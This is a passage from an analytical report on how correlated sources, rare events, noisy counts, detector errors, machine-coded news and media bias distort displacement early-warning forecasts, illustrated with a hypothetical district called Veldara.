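The variance never falls below ρσ², however many sources the analysts add. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of sources, K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]. The ten sources here are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to slightly less than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that the ceiling on precision tends to be "remarkably low".

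The correlation between sources' errors probably rises in a war, as reporters leave and the remaining outlets depend on the same few witnesses and spokesmen. An analyst who estimated the correlation in peacetime would then trust agreement between sources too much.

Using several AI systems to read the news does not remove a shared error if they all read the same articles. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had panels of language models discuss prediction-market questions. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect. On one question, models with identical evidence all fixed on the same misleading document and scored 0.46, an error of about 68 percentage points. When each model also had some documents that the others lacked, one kept an independent reading and its argument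 changed the panel's forecast, improving the score to 0.07, an error of about 26 points.

That example was only one question, but splitting the evidence also helped across the test sets. The method beat the strongest alternative by 13 per cent on 250 questions that Li and colleagues also used to tune a final adjustment, and by 18 per cent on 231 others, where they applied the adjustment without retuning it. Most of the gain from discussion disappeared when every model received the same documents.

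### False alarms when flight is rare

Suppose a system monitors 1,000 district-weeks (one district for one week each), and people flee en masse in 20 of them. The system detects 80 per cent of those 20 and raises a false alarm in some share of the other 980.

| | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mass flights detected | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 49 | 98 |
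| Total alerts | 65 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 25% | 14% |

The bottom row is precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be right. Recall is the share of real events that the system catches, here 80 per cent in both columns. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, in which p is the share of weeks with mass flight:

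precision = (p × recall) / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate].

When p is small, false alarms from quiet weeks make up most of the denominator. In the first column, catching all 20 flights would raise precision only from 25 to 29 per cent, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 40 per cent. This is why posts that create spurious surges are so damaging, even if each one has little effect on the average error. How far a single alert should change an analyst's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 16 in the first column and 8 in the second.

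Accuracy, the share of all weeks that the system classifies correctly, hides the problem. A system that never raises an alarm is right in 98 per cent of these weeks, while the one with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is right in only 95 per cent. Sudden rises were nearly as rare in Henningsen's data, so she chose between versions of her model by their precision and recall across different thresholds. For the yearly crisis warnings in the UNHCR workshop slides, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raised recall from 13 to 75 per cent but cut precision from 88 to 19 per cent.

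An agency could wait until two systems both raise an alarm. If both have the rates in the first column and their errors are independent, they would agree on about 13 of the 20 flights and on two or three false alarms, for a precision of 84 per cent. If the second system processes reprints of the articles that caused the first system's false alarms, it will repeat most of them and precision will stay close to 25 per cent.

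### Errors in the ground truth

Random error in the displacement counts makes the estimated slope less certain but does not flatten it. When Hutcheon and colleagues put errors of 10 and 20 units into the outcome instead of the predictor, the slope stayed at 1.00, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, rose from zero to 0.45 and then 0.89. More data can offset this uncertainty. If 60 per cent of the variance in the counts is real, a study that would have needed 100 observations with error-free counts needs 100/0.6, or about 167. The error also lowers R-squared, so a good forecast looks worse than it is.

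Errors that follow a pattern are harder to deal with. At the UNHCR workshop, a team forecasting flood displacement reported that IDMC's data was inconsistent between publishers and varied in geographical detail and in the length of the periods covered. In a model fitted across several countries, a difference in how agencies count displaced people could look like a difference in how people respond to floods.

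Comparing one dataset with another does not show which is right. In *Measurement Sophistry*, Öberg (2025) criticises Raleigh, Kishi and Linke for assessing four conflict datasets against their own, ACLED, because a test of validity needs a reference that at least approximates the ground truth. Öberg directs UCDP, so he has a stake in the dispute, but his objection would also apply to a comparison that used UCDP's data as the baseline.

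Gaps in the counts can make a warning system look worse or better than it is. The system described earlier gave 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones. If enumerators miss five of the 20 mass flights at random, the system will, on average, have detected four of those five. Those four correct alerts are then recorded as false, and measured precision falls from 25 to 18 per cent. If enumerators instead miss only the four flights that the system also missed, because nobody could reach those districts or post from them, the records contain only the 16 flights that the system detected. Its measured recall is then 100 per cent, although its true recall is 80 per cent.

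## How do slang, spam and duplicate reports mislead event and topic detection?

A detector is a program that checks whether a text belongs to a topic or reports an event. Missing relevant texts lowers its recall, and counting irrelevant ones lowers its precision.

### Word lists and local speech

The simplest detector counts words from a list. Suppose Veldara's list for leaving contains "leaving", "fleeing" and "evacuate". In local slang, "pulling the shutters" means abandoning a house, and "the Mill" is also the football team's nickname. In an ordinary week, the collector gathers two posts. One reads "pulling the shutters Friday, so is half our street", and the other "people leaving already and the Mill only 2–0 down".

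The program misses the family and counts the football. The total is one, which happens to be correct, so a check of the totals would find nothing wrong. Then the shelling starts. There is no match that week, nine people post that they are going, and only one of them uses a word on the list. The program again counts one. With insecurity buzz at six and one shelling in the news, the formula gives

40 × √(6/2) × √(1/1) × 1.25 = 87 families,

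when a correct count of nine would have given 260. The aid agency's alarm, set at 200, stays silent. The shelling itself changed the error, by stopping the football and multiplying the slang, so the model could not absorb it.

Adding "shutters" to the keyword list would catch the missing posts, but also advertisements from hardware shops. The full phrase "pulling the shutters" is safer, but it misses "shutters pulled, we're off". Sentences that mix two languages cause a similar problem, because a list in either language may cover only the irrelevant half. Sarcasm distorts post counts less than sentiment scores, because a sarcastic post about shelling still belongs in a count of posts about shelling.

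For Venezuela, Singh and colleagues tried to build local speech into their word lists from the start. They took the names of cities, states and regions in Venezuela and its neighbours from Statoids, a reference site for administrative divisions, and recorded both the official and the slang name of each place. They also added local phrases directly or indirectly related to moving to the words for each cause of migration. A list made for one crisis can't simply be translated for another. "ISIS" was an essential word in Iraq but irrelevant in Venezuela, where the team expected government and economic pressures to matter more.

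Much of this work was manual, and the team describes it as costly. In 2020 the team had finished the lists and was only starting to collect data, so it could not yet report how many extra posts it had found by including slang. Slang also changes, and people who fear surveillance have a reason to change it faster, so a list that worked at the start of a crisis may miss more posts each month.

Keyword lists can miss most of the relevant messages. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that processed more than 94 million tweets in the month after the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria. The researchers kept about two million that mentioned a specific place, labelled a random 500 by hand, and tested whether keywords could find three kinds of message: reports of missing people, requests or offers of shelter,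 and general requests for help. Overall, the keywords found 13 per cent of the relevant tweets. All the tweets they identified as reports of missing people were correct, but they found only 2 per cent of such reports.

The team had selected tweets by place name before that test. A tweet asking for help that gave only a neighbourhood's nickname was probably not among the 500, so recall over the whole stream may have been even lower.

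Recall of 13 per cent would be tolerable in a large country if it stayed constant. But in a district where three people a week post about leaving, a system with that recall would detect an average of 0.4 posts a week. It would detect none in most weeks, so a week with one would look like a surge.

### Topic models and words that belong everywhere

Topic models such as Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which the yearly displacement forecasts use, do not need the list. They work best on documents long enough to contain many related words. A twelve-word post contains few, so common words with little meaning easily get into the topics.

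Churchill and Singh, in *Topic-Noise Models*, distinguish two kinds of words that interfere with topic detection. Generic noise words, such as "today" and "said", carry little meaning in the collection. Flood words are relevant, but they occur in so many posts that they can't separate one topic from another, such as "covid" in posts about the pandemic. In posts collected about Veldara, "Veldara" would be a flood word.

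Standard LDA assumes that every word in a post comes from one of the post's topics. Churchill and Singh's model, the Topic-Noise Discriminator (TND), allows each word to come either from a topic or from a single noise distribution shared by all posts. The program goes through the collection many times, reassigning words as it goes. If it has so far assigned a word T times to the topic and N times to noise, the average chance that it treats the word as a topic word next time is roughly

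√T / (√T + √N),

leaving out a constant that tilts the choice towards topics. A word with 81 topic assignments and 9 noise assignments has a chance of 9/(9 + 3), or 75 per cent. The program learns the noise words from the collection, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

Churchill and Singh also built a hybrid, Noiseless LDA (NLDA), which runs ordinary LDA and then uses TND's noise distribution to remove words from its topics. They tested the models on more than 1.4 million tweets about the 2020 US election, generating 30 topics with each model, and three people then labelled each topic independently. In the table, noise penetration measures how far a set of 50 known noise words, compiled with social scientists and CNN researchers, got into the topics. CSTM is an earlier model that also tries to filter noise.

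| Model | Noise penetration | Topics that all three judges labelled alike | Share of those that were distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.87 | 14 | 57% |
| CSTM | 0.25 | 14 | 57% |
| TND | 0.02 | 4 | 100% |
| NLDA | 0.25 | 13 | 85% |

TND removed almost all the noise, but the judges could agree on only four of its topics. It had probably also removed some words that helped people recognise what a topic was about. The hybrid let more noise through but was more useful because its topics were far easier to read.

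Filtering can also remove words that a warning system needs. If analysts collect posts by searching for words about migration, "leaving" will turn up in posts about food, violence and clinics, and the model may class it as a flood word, even though the analysts may want to know how often people write it. They can avoid the problem by measuring volume before any filtering and using the filtered topics to sort posts by subject.

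Noise words also change as a crisis develops. The name of a new offensive may mark a distinct topic in its first week but appear in posts on every topic by its fourth. *Dynamic Topic-Noise Models for Social Media* (Churchill and Singh) therefore extends the method to let both topics and noise change over time.

### Posts that never reach the detector

Even a perfect detector can count only the posts it receives, and for years most researchers got their posts from two free Twitter streams. One was a random sample of about 1 per cent of all public tweets. The other supplied tweets that matched keywords the researcher chose, up to a limit.

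Yates, Kolcz and colleagues, in *Effects of Sampling on Twitter Trend Detection*, measured how using a random sample instead of all tweets affects the results. One of them worked at Twitter, and they had every public tweet from 2012. They counted words about flu and compared the weekly totals with Google Flu Trends, an estimate based on searches. They then repeated the comparison with random samples of different sizes. For the United States as a whole, a 1 per cent sample kept 99 per cent of the correlation found with all the tweets. For 70 individual cities, the average correlation fell from 0.43 with all the tweets to 0.18 with a 1 per cent sample, and was 0.37 with a 10 per cent sample.

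The difference comes mostly from the number of posts. If a country produces 100,000 relevant posts a week, a 1 per cent sample contains about 1,000, give or take 3 per cent. If Veldara produces 100 a week, the sample contains one on average, and in 37 per cent of weeks it contains none. Yates and colleagues suggest using monthly totals or larger areas, which reduces the error but would remove the detail that makes a warning of flight from one district useful.

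Even the full data gave a correlation of only 0.43 for the average city, so sampling explains only part of the error. Yates and colleagues suspect that some of the rest comes from people who were not ill but tweeted about flu because it was in the news. Posts about Veldara from people who have only read about it would cause the same kind of error.

Twitter's keyword stream could fail in a worse way, because it delivered at most 50 matching tweets a second and withheld the rest. In *Variation across Scales*, Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020) rebuilt the complete stream for two sets of keywords by dividing the words among several connections. For 25 words related to cyberbullying, a single connection had collected only 53 per cent of the tweets. This share ranged from 78 per cent in the quietest hour of the day to 41 per cent in the busiest.

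Such a limit removes the most posts when people are posting most. Fifty tweets a second is 180,000 an hour, so if tweets about a war triple from 150,000 an hour to 450,000, the number collected rises by only 20 per cent, to 180,000. Tweets from Veldara come through the same stream, so an attack on the capital could cut the number collected from Veldara by more than half even if nothing there had changed.

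The loss also differed by language. In the second dataset, of tweets linking to YouTube, the single connection caught 89 per cent of those in Japanese and Korean and 93 per cent of the others, because Japanese and Korean users posted heavily during the busiest hours. Wu and colleagues also found that a tweet's chance of being collected depended on the millisecond it was sent. Spammers could therefore have timed their tweets to appear more often in researchers' data.

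Twitter reported how many tweets it had withheld, and Wu and colleagues found the numbers accurate. Analysts could therefore correct the totals, but not recover the content of the missing tweets. Analysts working on a warning system today need to know whether their platform has a similar limit and whether it reports how many posts it withholds.

### Reposts and spam

Many of the collected posts are copies. In the complete sets of tweets that Wu and colleagues collected, retweets made up 64 per cent of those about cyberbullying and 63 per cent of those linking to YouTube. If posts about Veldara follow the same pattern, only three or four in every ten would be original.

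A repost shows attention, but it doesn't show that another family is leaving. Originals and reposts are worth keeping as separate series because the ratio between them is also informative. Ten people describing the same explosion in their own words are better evidence than one description reposted nine times. Platforms label ordinary reposts, so they are easy to separate automatically. Copied and pasted text has no such label, so a program has to compare the wording, using a threshold for how similar two posts must be to count as one. A strict threshold misses copies with a changed word or an added emoji, but a loose one may merge posts from two families who both wrote "we are leaving tonight".

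Spam needs the same treatment because it inflates post counts. A bus company that posts "leaving for the border every hour" in forty groups adds forty to the count of posts about leaving. Its advertisements might increase with demand for seats, and if so, they are worth tracking separately as advertisements.

Following selected accounts is one way to avoid spam. Yates and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which tweets from 500,000 expert users contained less spam than the 1 per cent sample and carried breaking news slightly sooner. They note that these users don't represent everyone else, and the families in Veldara's villages are unlikely to be among them.

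### False and repeated events in machine-coded news

Traditional event-coding programs, a different kind of detector used for news, find the subject, verb and object of a sentence and assign the action to a category. Such a program records "the army shelled Veldara's market" as an attack by the army in Veldara. It may record "ten years ago today, the army shelled Veldara's market" as the same attack, with today's date.

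In a *Science* article on GDELT and the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) identified a main source of duplicates: programs read one sentence at a time and so lose the context that marks an event as old. They also followed the links in GDELT's protest records up to July 2014 back to the original articles. Only 21 per cent of the working links led to a real, current protest that another record had not already covered. Even after they filtered out duplicates and obviously irrelevant records, just under half of the remaining records described actual protests.

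ICEWS did better than GDELT. About 80 per cent of its filtered records concerned protests, though it still had duplicates. Predictive Heuristics' earlier *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) also ranked ICEWS higher. It found that ICEWS was about 75 per cent accurate when measured against trained human coders, and that GDELT had many false positives.

False records would do less harm if they rose and fell with real ones. Wang and colleagues tested this in Latin America by comparing two automated systems, GDELT and ICEWS, with a set of protests that people had coded by hand from local and international news. The average correlation with the hand-coded series was 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS, and the two systems correlated with each other at only 0.32. Agreement was higher when events were counted by week or month, and during large surges such as the Venezuelan protests of early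 2014. The systems were therefore better at detecting major unrest than at distinguishing one ordinary week from another.

GDELT kept adding sources, so Wang and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a spike in its data reflected more events or more newspapers. Cleaning the data also cannot restore events the press never covered, as their co-author David Lazer pointed out to Northeastern University.

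The problem appears to have persisted. *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025) compared 1,200 GDELT records from 2021 with the original articles. The participants and the type of event were both correct in about 56 per cent of records from English articles and 53 per cent of those from other languages. These figures are somewhat generous because the study counted incomplete entries as correct. The similar scores suggest that translation was a smaller problem than the coding itself.

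The 21 and 55 per cent figures measure different things, so they don't show that accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues checked whether a record represented a unique and current protest, while the later study checked whether its fields matched the text. A correctly coded report of an old protest would fail only the first check.

The 2025 study also found that duplicates made up as much as 20 per cent of GDELT's records from the United States. It counted two records as duplicates if they shared the same participants, type and place and fell within 24 hours of each other. That rule would merge two real shellings of Veldara on the same day. It would also miss two reports of the same shelling if the program had recorded "army" in one and "government" in the other, which is quite likely when the fields are wrong almost half the time. The EU asylum agency's system counts each GDELT event once, but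 this avoids duplicates only where GDELT has recognised the copies as one event.

### IDMC's experience with displacement news

IDMC has used an automatic tool, IDETECT, to detect displacement since 2018. It scans news and reports from the UN and charities, discards what seems irrelevant, and extracts the cause, the place and the number of people. IDMC's analysts then check and correct the results before anything enters the database, according to IDMC's *Monitoring platform*.

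Poletto, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Annotated Resources for Internal Displacement Monitoring*, worked with IDMC to find out where the IDETECT tool went wrong. IDETECT gathered news using a broad set of GDELT's topic labels so that it would miss little. For 2019, those labels covered about a million articles. IDMC's experts read a random sample in English and judged 91 articles relevant and 102 irrelevant, so over half the sample was irrelevant. Such a search easily picks up irrelevant articles because the team's search words included "swept", "storm" and "sacked", which also occur in reports about elections, political rows and football managers.

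IDETECT's most frequent errors concerned relevance, places and numbers of people. It also processed only articles originally published in English, although GDELT translated the rest. To support better tools, six annotators labelled articles in English, French and Spanish. To measure agreement, three of them read each of 40 English articles. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

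| What the experts had to identify | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Whether the article is relevant | 0.72 |
| Cause of displacement | 0.72 |
| Recent news or a summary of older events | 0.58 |
| Number of people or homes | 0.52 |
| Date of displacement | 0.33 |
| Place people left | 0.30 |

The experts agreed least on where and when people had been displaced, the details a weekly forecast for one district most depends on. These figures are rough because they come from only 19 relevant articles. But if specialists reading the same article choose different places, part of the error lies in the reporting, and a better program would not remove that part. An article may name a province in the headline, a town in the second paragraph and a camp at the end. Paying more people to read the article doesn't necessarily help either, because agreement among crowd workers was close to chance.

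Poletto and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the labels. They scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The better classifiers reached about 0.83 for relevance but only 0.62 for separating recent news from summaries of older events. The second score was likely to be low with only 95 articles to learn from, but it still shows that recirculated news is harder to spot than irrelevant news, because recent news and summaries of older events use the same words.

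IDMC also explored a filter for tweets in *Exploring machine learning workflows to filter out internal displacement events on Twitter* (2021). In 2024 it pilot-tested a new tool that covers far more languages. According to IDMC's *Global harmonized data on internal displacement to inform prevention, response and solutions* (2025), the tool detects displacement in text in more than 42 languages and classifies conflict and disaster displacement with 94 per cent accuracy. Cause was one of the two things the experts had agreed on most in 2021, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the tool handles dates and places. An average across so many languages can also hide a poor result in one of them.

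Errors in these records can affect where money goes. IDMC reports that its event data contributed to 77 automated alerts covering 46 countries, and that they helped a UN emergency fund decide to allocate $17 million to South Sudan and Niger. Before adding up displacements over 30 days, the alert system removes repeated entries for the same event. According to HDX, the UN platform that runs the system, it keeps the recommended figure, or the latest one if none is recommended. But if two analysts record one flood under different event numbers, the system counts the same displaced people twice.

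### What language models improve, and what they don't

A large language model can do all of these jobs from a written instruction, with no word list and few or no labelled examples. Al-Emadi and colleagues gave Mistral-NeMo, a small model from 2024, a short description of the task and tried it on their 500 earthquake tweets.

| Type of message | Keywords: precision | Keywords: recall | Model: precision | Model: recall |
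|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Shelter | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Help in general | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

For every 100 relevant tweets, the keywords found 13 and also flagged about nine irrelevant ones, while the model found 72 and also flagged about 61 irrelevant ones. The model is clearly better for spotting the start of an event, and a newer one would probably do better still. But almost half of the tweets it flagged were irrelevant, so its count is not a reliable estimate of the number of people in need.

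The wording of the instruction mattered too. A longer version that described each category cut recall for general help requests from 0.48 to 0.23 and raised precision from 0.55 to 0.69. Per 100 real requests, the model would have flagged about 33 tweets with the long instruction and 87 with the short one. If a warning system switched from the long instruction to the short one in the middle of a crisis, its count of help requests would jump to more than two and a half times its previous level. Replacing the model could cause a similar jump. After either change, analysts would have to run the new version over the old posts before they could refit the forecast.

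Language models can also help filter out old news. The system in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* (2025) first selects articles that might concern a known event, then uses a model to check whether the text discusses a *recent* event of that type in that place. An article marking the anniversary of the shelling should fail this check even though it contains the right words. The method worked with English, Spanish and French articles. Replacing GPT-3.5 with either of two sizes of the open model Llama 3 made the results only slightly worse, so a small agency could run such a check on its own computers. However, the method needs a list of known events, which may not exist for a district without reporters.

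Informal place names are a more stubborn problem. GDELT Project's *Generative AI Experiments*, from the time of GPT-4, describe a model that picked out well-known Western places but missed many local ones. Its list changed from run to run, once leaving out Moscow, and sometimes included cities that the text never mentioned. GDELT Project builds competing software, and its results are out of date because models have improved greatly since. The reason it gave for the failures may still apply to a name like "the Mill", because models learn place names from text and few people outside Veldara have written about it.

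*Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) examined 43 disasters with ten open-weight models in ten languages. It reports a related fault, in which a place name can prompt a model to describe damage that it has no evidence for. The study also measured how much each model had already learned about each disaster, since remembered facts could be one source of the fabrication. This error would be difficult for a warning system because it could recur across many posts. If a town is known mainly for being bombed, a model might read every vague post about "last night in" that town as a report of bombing. Analysts could test for this by replacing the town's name with an invented one and checking whether the model's answer changes.

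For now, researchers mostly recommend keeping people involved. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) concludes that the models help people code events but are not good enough to replace them. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026), which uses a model to extract disasters from UN reports, attaches the source passage and a confidence flag to every record. It limits the records to supplementing databases after human review and rules out operational use. Human review suits a database that IDMC updates over weeks, but with a million posts in the first days of an offensive, analysts could at best check a sample.

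The effect of dialect is the least certain. Al-Emadi and colleagues give no separate results for it, and IDMC reports one accuracy figure for all its languages. A model that handles formal Arabic or Spanish well may still fail on everyday dialect, and if only a few test posts were in dialect, the overall score would barely show it. A useful test for Veldara would be to have local people label a few hundred posts, including plenty of slang, from both quiet and violent weeks. If recall were 70 per cent in the quiet weeks and 40 per cent in the violent ones, the system would miss most posts about leaving when people were actually leaving, whatever its average score.

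## How do partisan and state-controlled media distort the record of events?

A program that codes every article correctly can still record only what somebody published. Before an attack on Veldara becomes a row in a dataset, a reporter has to reach the place or find a witness, an editor has to run the story, and someone has to write down who attacked and how many people died. Selection bias means that some kinds of event are more likely to be published than others. A newspaper with no political leanings can still have selection bias if its reporters live in the capital. Description bias means that the published details are skewed in one direction.

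### What reporters can reach

Measuring which events the news misses requires a list from another source. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared international news reports with a military database of nearly all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Attacks were more likely to be reported in areas with mobile phone coverage. The reported attacks alone would have suggested that phone coverage increases violence, but the military data showed no effect. In a summary for the journal, Weidmann warned that missing reports can make violent places look peaceful.

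Mobile phone coverage may even reduce violence. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence*, which models how radio signals spread across Afghanistan, found that areas with just enough coverage were 2 percentage points less likely to suffer an attack. The reduction was larger near towns and main roads, where residents were more likely to notice insurgents. The new phone mast in the earlier example could therefore make Veldara safer while raising the number of recorded events.

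Weidmann also proposes a check that needs no military records. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without phones. If the apparent effect of phones on violence shrinks as researchers look at deadlier attacks, differences in reporting explain at least part of that effect. He found this pattern in the African data behind the dispute over phones and violence. Analysts could run the same check on a displacement model, but it would not recover unreported small attacks, and one or two of those may be enough to make a village's residents flee.

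News-based records often put events in the wrong place. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Weidmann compared 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 that appeared in both the military database and news-based records. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the position soldiers logged by GPS. The errors grew with distance from populated areas and were smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights, probably because more people can safely visit the site of a bomb afterwards. An error of 15 km hardly matters to a national forecast, but it could move a battle from Veldara's villages into the next district.

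Afghanistan had unusually good records for such a test. For other countries, *Known unknowns* (Dietrich and Eck, 2020) compared the events in UCDP's dataset that came from the media with those that came from other sources. The media severely under-reported events in African countries, and coverage also varied with a country's international trade and with local access to communication technology. In a model that compares countries, these differences in coverage could look like differences in violence. Shaver's *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* compared news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria, and also found the datasets to be systematically skewed.

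Events without deaths are even harder to find. Öberg cites Croicu and Eck's comparison of ACLED with the records of a UN peacekeeping mission in Darfur. Both sources listed troop movements, but none appeared in both. This is a serious gap for early warning, because some families leave when they see soldiers arriving, before any shooting. ACLED tries to record such movements, while UCDP covers only lethal violence.

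Poor access can damage a displacement model without the damage showing in its test results. Suppose Veldara and a remote district each have ten attacks in a month, and 200 families flee each place. Reporters and enumerators depend on the same roads and phones, so both miss most of what happens in the remote district.

| | Veldara | Remote district |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks in the news | 8 | 2 |
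| Families who fled | 200 | 200 |
| Families in the official count | 200 | 50 |

A model fitted to these figures would estimate 25 families per reported attack, which matches the official count exactly in both districts but misses 150 of the 400 families. If enumerators had counted everyone in the remote district, the analysts would at least have seen that something was wrong, because the number of families would not have risen with the number of reported attacks.

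### What editors choose to publish

The world's press watched Libya closely in 2011, so differences in coverage probably owe more to what newspapers chose to report than to what information they could get. Baum and Zhukov (2015), in *Filtering revolution*, collected 213,406 articles mentioning Libya from 2,252 newspapers in 113 countries. The articles run from the first protests in Tunisia in December 2010 until just after the death of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. They also compiled a list of 1,510 events in Libya from news agencies and broadcasters outside that collection. They estimated how events on one day changed the chance that a newspaper would publish something about Libya the next day.

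| Change in Libya on the previous day | Newspapers in non-democracies | Newspapers in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Protests rise from 0 to 3 | −45% | No clear change |
| Civilians killed or wounded by rebels rise from 0 to 18 | +131% | No clear change |
| Civilians killed or wounded by the government rise from 0 to 130 | No clear change | +8% |

Baum and Zhukov think autocratic governments fear that their own citizens will copy a successful revolt, so media in those countries play down protest and dwell on rebels' crimes. Editors in democracies mostly try to attract readers, so they favour drama and change over stability. In Libya, that preference biased their coverage towards the rebels. A warning system that used only newspapers from democracies would still have had a slanted record.

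Baum and Zhukov found little evidence that newspapers in democracies were simply supporting their own side, although most countries that intervened against Gaddafi were democracies. They tested this by comparing NATO members with other democracies after the intervention began. However, they counted any article containing the word "Libya", so the results show when newspapers paid attention to the country, but not whether they reported the previous day's killings. The study also covers foreign newspapers, and a government fighting a war at home probably puts more pressure on its press than one watching from abroad.

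Suppose all of Veldara's insecurity buzz came from newspapers in a neighbouring autocracy, and their coverage changed as much as it did in the table's non-democracies. After protests, a 45 per cent fall in articles would multiply the forecast by √0.55, or 0.74. After a rebel attack on civilians, a 131 per cent rise would multiply it by √2.31, or 1.52. The forecast would be about twice as high after the attack as after the protests, even if the same number of families were preparing to leave.

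The slant also affects timing. In February and March 2011, coverage in democracies rose sharply after reports of protests and government repression, while coverage in non-democracies stayed flat until the first report that rebels had killed civilians. A warning system that relied only on media from non-democracies would have missed the opening weeks of the uprising, when a warning would have been most useful.

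Removing state-owned newspapers would not solve this, because the state owned only 23 per cent of newspapers in the average non-democracy in the Libya study. Governments also influence private newspapers through licences, taxes and speech laws, and owners and journalists learn which stories to avoid. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, rated the press as free in only 2 per cent of non-democracies in 2011. Baum and Zhukov found no consistent link between state ownership and how often a newspaper covered Libya, but they did not test whether state-owned papers reacted differently to particular kinds of event.

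Newspapers under the same pressures also make similar choices. Those in non-democracies were significantly more likely than those in democracies to agree on whether to cover Libya on a given day. Sharing a private owner can have a similar effect. Baum and Zhukov (2018), in *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict*, examined 591,532 articles about US-led military operations in Libya, Iraq, Afghanistan and Kosovo, and found that newspapers with the same owner covered them more similarly. Five newspapers with one owner therefore probably provide less evidence than five independent sources.

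### Who gets the blame, and how many died

The evidence that media cover events selectively is stronger than the evidence that they exaggerate death tolls. Weidmann compared media and military reports of the same clashes in Afghanistan. The two agreed on the number of casualties in about half the cases, and the media showed no tendency to overstate or understate it. This finding applies to totals from the international press. Weidmann points out that the military had less reason to falsify a total than to record a dead civilian as an insurgent, so his comparison is less informative about who the victims were.

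How a dataset classifies victims can greatly change its count of civilian deaths. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke, defending ACLED's approach, contrasted its 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021 with 28 in UCDP's data. Öberg replied that the 28 came from only one of UCDP's categories. UCDP had recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico across deliberate attacks on civilians and fighting between armed groups such as cartels, while ACLED's total for all victims was about 8,320 by Öberg's calculation. UCDP classed 110 of its dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and left the rest as unknown because its sources did not allow a confident judgement.

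A forecaster who uses civilian deaths as a sign of danger would therefore enter 6,739 or 110 for the same country and year, depending on the dataset. When all deaths are counted, the dataset with the higher civilian count has the lower total. The datasets can differ in this way without anyone having lied. Neither is obviously better for predicting flight, because people may flee a gun battle between cartels whether or not the dead were civilians.

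Different definitions make such comparisons hard to interpret. UCDP requires at least 25 deaths in a calendar year before it includes a conflict, while ACLED has no such threshold. A lower event count in UCDP could mean that its sources missed events or that its rules excluded them. Raleigh and colleagues also wrote that UCDP had left out violence by Pokot militias in Kenya, but Öberg found nine conflicts involving the Pokot in UCDP's data, with more than twice as many deaths as in ACLED's. *Measurement issues in conflict event data* (Öberg and Yilmaz, 2025) continues the argument about what causes the differences. Forecasters who switch from one dataset to the other should therefore refit their model.

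Who carried out an attack affects where people go as well as how many leave. Suppose the shelling of Veldara's market drives out 150 families, and 80 per cent of families usually flee away from their attackers. If the army fired the shells, 120 families go east, towards rebel territory, and 30 go west. The state newspaper blames the rebels, so the model forecasts 30 families going east and 120 going west. The total is correct, but the aid agency prepares for 90 too few families in the east.

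Governments sometimes admit to killing civilians, even though this costs them public support. *Strategic Reporting*, by Gibilisco and Steinberg, models this choice and explains it partly by the possibility that an aid or human rights organisation will investigate. A government that expects investigators to find the bodies has less to gain from hiding them. If this is right, official statements are likely to become less candid when investigators lose access, which is also when analysts have the fewest other sources.

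### When access changes during the crisis

A model can adjust for a constant bias in reporting, but war changes the conditions for reporting. In the most extreme case, the government cuts off phones and the internet and keeps reporters out. An event dataset doesn't include attacks that nobody reported, so a week of blackout has the same event count as a week of peace, which is zero.

Analysts can often detect a full communications blackout by watching posts unrelated to the war. If posts about football and the weather stop in the same hour as posts about shelling, the phones have probably failed, and analysts should record the week's figure as "unknown" instead of zero. A blackout may itself be a warning, since a government might cut communications just before an offensive. But this check does not detect censorship that removes only the posts about shelling, because the unrelated posts continue.

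The 2022 fighting in Ethiopia, where media blackouts had restricted reporting during the war, shows how much can be missed. UCDP recorded more than 162,000 deaths there that year, more than in any other conflict, and other estimates go as high as 500,000. Öberg criticizes ACLED for not mentioning this war among the deadliest conflicts in its review of 2022, but he does not show that the blackouts caused the omission. A forecaster would have had trouble choosing a death toll, since the highest estimate is about three times UCDP's figure. A model that treats deaths as a cause of flight would give very different forecasts for the two.

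Access can also improve in the middle of a crisis. When reporters enter a town after a siege, they may publish reports of months of killings within a few days. A program that dates events by publication will show a sharp rise in violence just as the fighting ends, and could forecast mass flight while families are returning home. Dating events by when they happened avoids this error, but the reports still come too late for a live warning.

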